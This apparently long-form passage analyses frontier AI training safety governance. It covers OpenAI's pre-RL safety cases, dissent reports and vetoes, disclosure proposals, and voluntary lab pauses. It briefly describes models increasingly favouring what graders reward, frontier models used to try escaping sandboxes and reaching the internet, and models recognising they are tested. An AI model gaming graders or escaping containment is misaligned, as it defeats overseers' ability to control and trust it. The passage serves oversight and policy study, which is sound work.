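The rate may not stay constant either. If models increasingly favour what a grader rewards as RL goes on, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found, a short trial run would end before much of that shift happened. The large run also produces a more capable model, which could escape from an environment that contained the trial model.

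Developers can reduce the gap by using their strongest models to attack the environment. OpenAI wrote in November that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Its September guidelines, as summarised by The Indian Express, recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers, after a safety analysis of the exercise. A sandbox that has contained the latest checkpoint is likely to contain the next one if the model improves gradually, which the safety margins described earlier also assume.

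### The documents OpenAI wants before an RL run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI asked for safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

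The most detailed account is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, which OpenAI was still putting into practice at the time. The document covers three technical subjects: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it in real time. OpenAI then wants several people to challenge the argument:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
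- Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. In August, OpenAI expected staff to decide whether to pause, so this is a clear improvement. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

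The vetoes address a problem OpenAI had already had. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no security measures. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took such reports seriously and recognised that it needed to move faster on security.

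Under the new guidelines, a single worried reviewer could have stopped the work. However, the reviewers are senior staff at the company whose release dates are at stake, and the dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to be blunt. Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI in early October warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

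Under its three-stage review scheme of November, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when staff know least about a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment as the model gets wider access. OpenAI acknowledges that the scheme's requirements slow its releases.

### Abilities the model does not have yet

A safety case written before training can't include test results from the finished model. The developer could argue that the model will be too weak to do serious harm, but for a frontier run that is a capability forecast, with all the problems described earlier. Better evidence is available from three other sources.

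Developers can argue that their safeguards would hold against a model of a stated strength. They can test that claim with existing models, as in OpenAI's sandbox attacks, but the evidence gets weaker the further the assumed model's strength exceeds that of any attacker they have.

Developers can also point to their own design decisions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for borrowing safety cases from engineering without including these decisions. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are only one step in the argument. Feakins and his colleagues object that in AI safety cases, developers mostly conclude that a model is safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it. The paper suggests considering changes to training that limit a model's ability to help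 with chemical or biological weapons, and weighing the risks of a new architecture before building it, for example if it would hide the model's reasoning.

Staff can make those decisions before the model exists, so this is probably the most useful thing a pre-training document could contain. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL, and by then the developer has already fixed the architecture and the pretraining text. According to Mint, the researchers fired by OpenAI had raised the concern that potential new architectures could speed up capabilities and make the models harder to understand or control. Feakins and colleagues also object in general to splitting a safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at each step affect the others.

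The document can also state its assumptions and what happens if one fails. For example, it could say that the case holds only while checkpoints solve fewer than 10% of a set of sandbox-escape tasks, and that staff will pause the run if they reach that level. The guidelines already treat a new security flaw this way, and recommend fixed blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested. An unexpected test score could be another trigger. The developer then doesn't need to predict when the model will reach 10%, as long as staff test often enough to notice.

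Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They think this is a fair criticism of a safety case written at the end to justify a release, which engineers call "paper safety", but a weaker one if staff build the case throughout development. They are also sceptical of reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, because Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. OpenAI's dissent report looks similar to a risk case, but it still seems worth having because the people who write the main case want their run to go ahead.

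### Who sees the argument before training

Several proposals described earlier would have a developer disclose something before a run, but the contents and the recipients differ.

| Proposal | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Expected capability, dates, compute and training data | The public, with sensitive parts only for governments or other trusted bodies | Compare the forecast with the other figures, and later with the tests |
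| EU AI Act | Notice that the run will exceed 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission | Enforce duties on testing, security and reporting |
| METR's template | A safety case for a stated amount of extra compute | An outside reviewer | Refuse approval |
| Amodei's legislation | An assessment of alignment, monitoring and security | Regulators | Block the run |
| OpenAI's guidelines | A safety case | Senior leaders and internal oversight bodies | Each reviewing leader can veto the run |

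Belfield's proposal concerns how capable the model will be, while Amodei's and OpenAI's mainly concern how well prepared the company is. A developer could usefully cover both in one sentence by publishing the level of danger its safeguards are built for, which anyone could then compare with the test results after training. OpenAI's December 2025 statement came close to this, so outsiders can now see that the level it assumed was too low.

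A full public safety case would be less wise, because describing the sandbox and its weak points would help an attacker. Companies also guard their architectures. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access", but Mint reports that the company excluded model architectures from what employees should share with them. Existing rules do little to make up for the missing information. OpenAI's compliance framework for Californian and European law covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, those it uses internally, so it does not cover planned models.

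### When only one company stops

The usual objection to holding a run is that rivals will keep going. OpenAI's two halts came to 25 days. If time horizons double every four months and OpenAI had made no progress during the halts, its next model's time horizon would be about 13% shorter, or 18% shorter at METR's fastest doubling time. These figures overstate the loss from the halts, because some work continued, but they leave out the longer hold on the largest run. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a delay of this size would set a company back but usually wouldn't change who is ahead.

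In February 2026, this objection led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. The company argued that a careful company that stops could leave the field to careless ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument depends on rivals being more careless than the company that stops. Kokotajlo, quoted in DT Next, thinks OpenAI had very bad security but other AI companies were not much better. If the companies are about equally careless, a pause by one changes who leads without making the leader much more dangerous. Each company is also likely to think of itself as the careful one, and each judges for itself whether its lead is large enough.

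In Anthropic's defence, a company under pressure may keep a limited promise when it would break an unlimited one. OpenAI has an escape clause too, but a narrower one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Others can see whether a rival has released such a model, but in a close race a company could claim at almost any time that it lacks a significant lead.

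Voluntary pauses continued after Anthropic's change, which Transformer had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI stopped training twice within eight months of that headline, and Anthropic itself postponed a pretraining run in November. Anthropic set a January target for starting the run, though, and a target date may make it harder for a company to admit that its safeguards aren't ready.

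Both companies now say they want rules that would also bind their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also wants international standards, partly to solve collective-action problems, in which every company would benefit if all of them held back, but a company that holds back alone loses out. The standards would define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards have to be.

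Companies would need such definitions before they could promise one another to wait until safeguards are ready. They would also need outsiders who can check that the promise is kept. Under access terms like Anthropic's, METR might be able to confirm that a sandbox works without learning that the company was about to train a model whose reasoning nobody could read.
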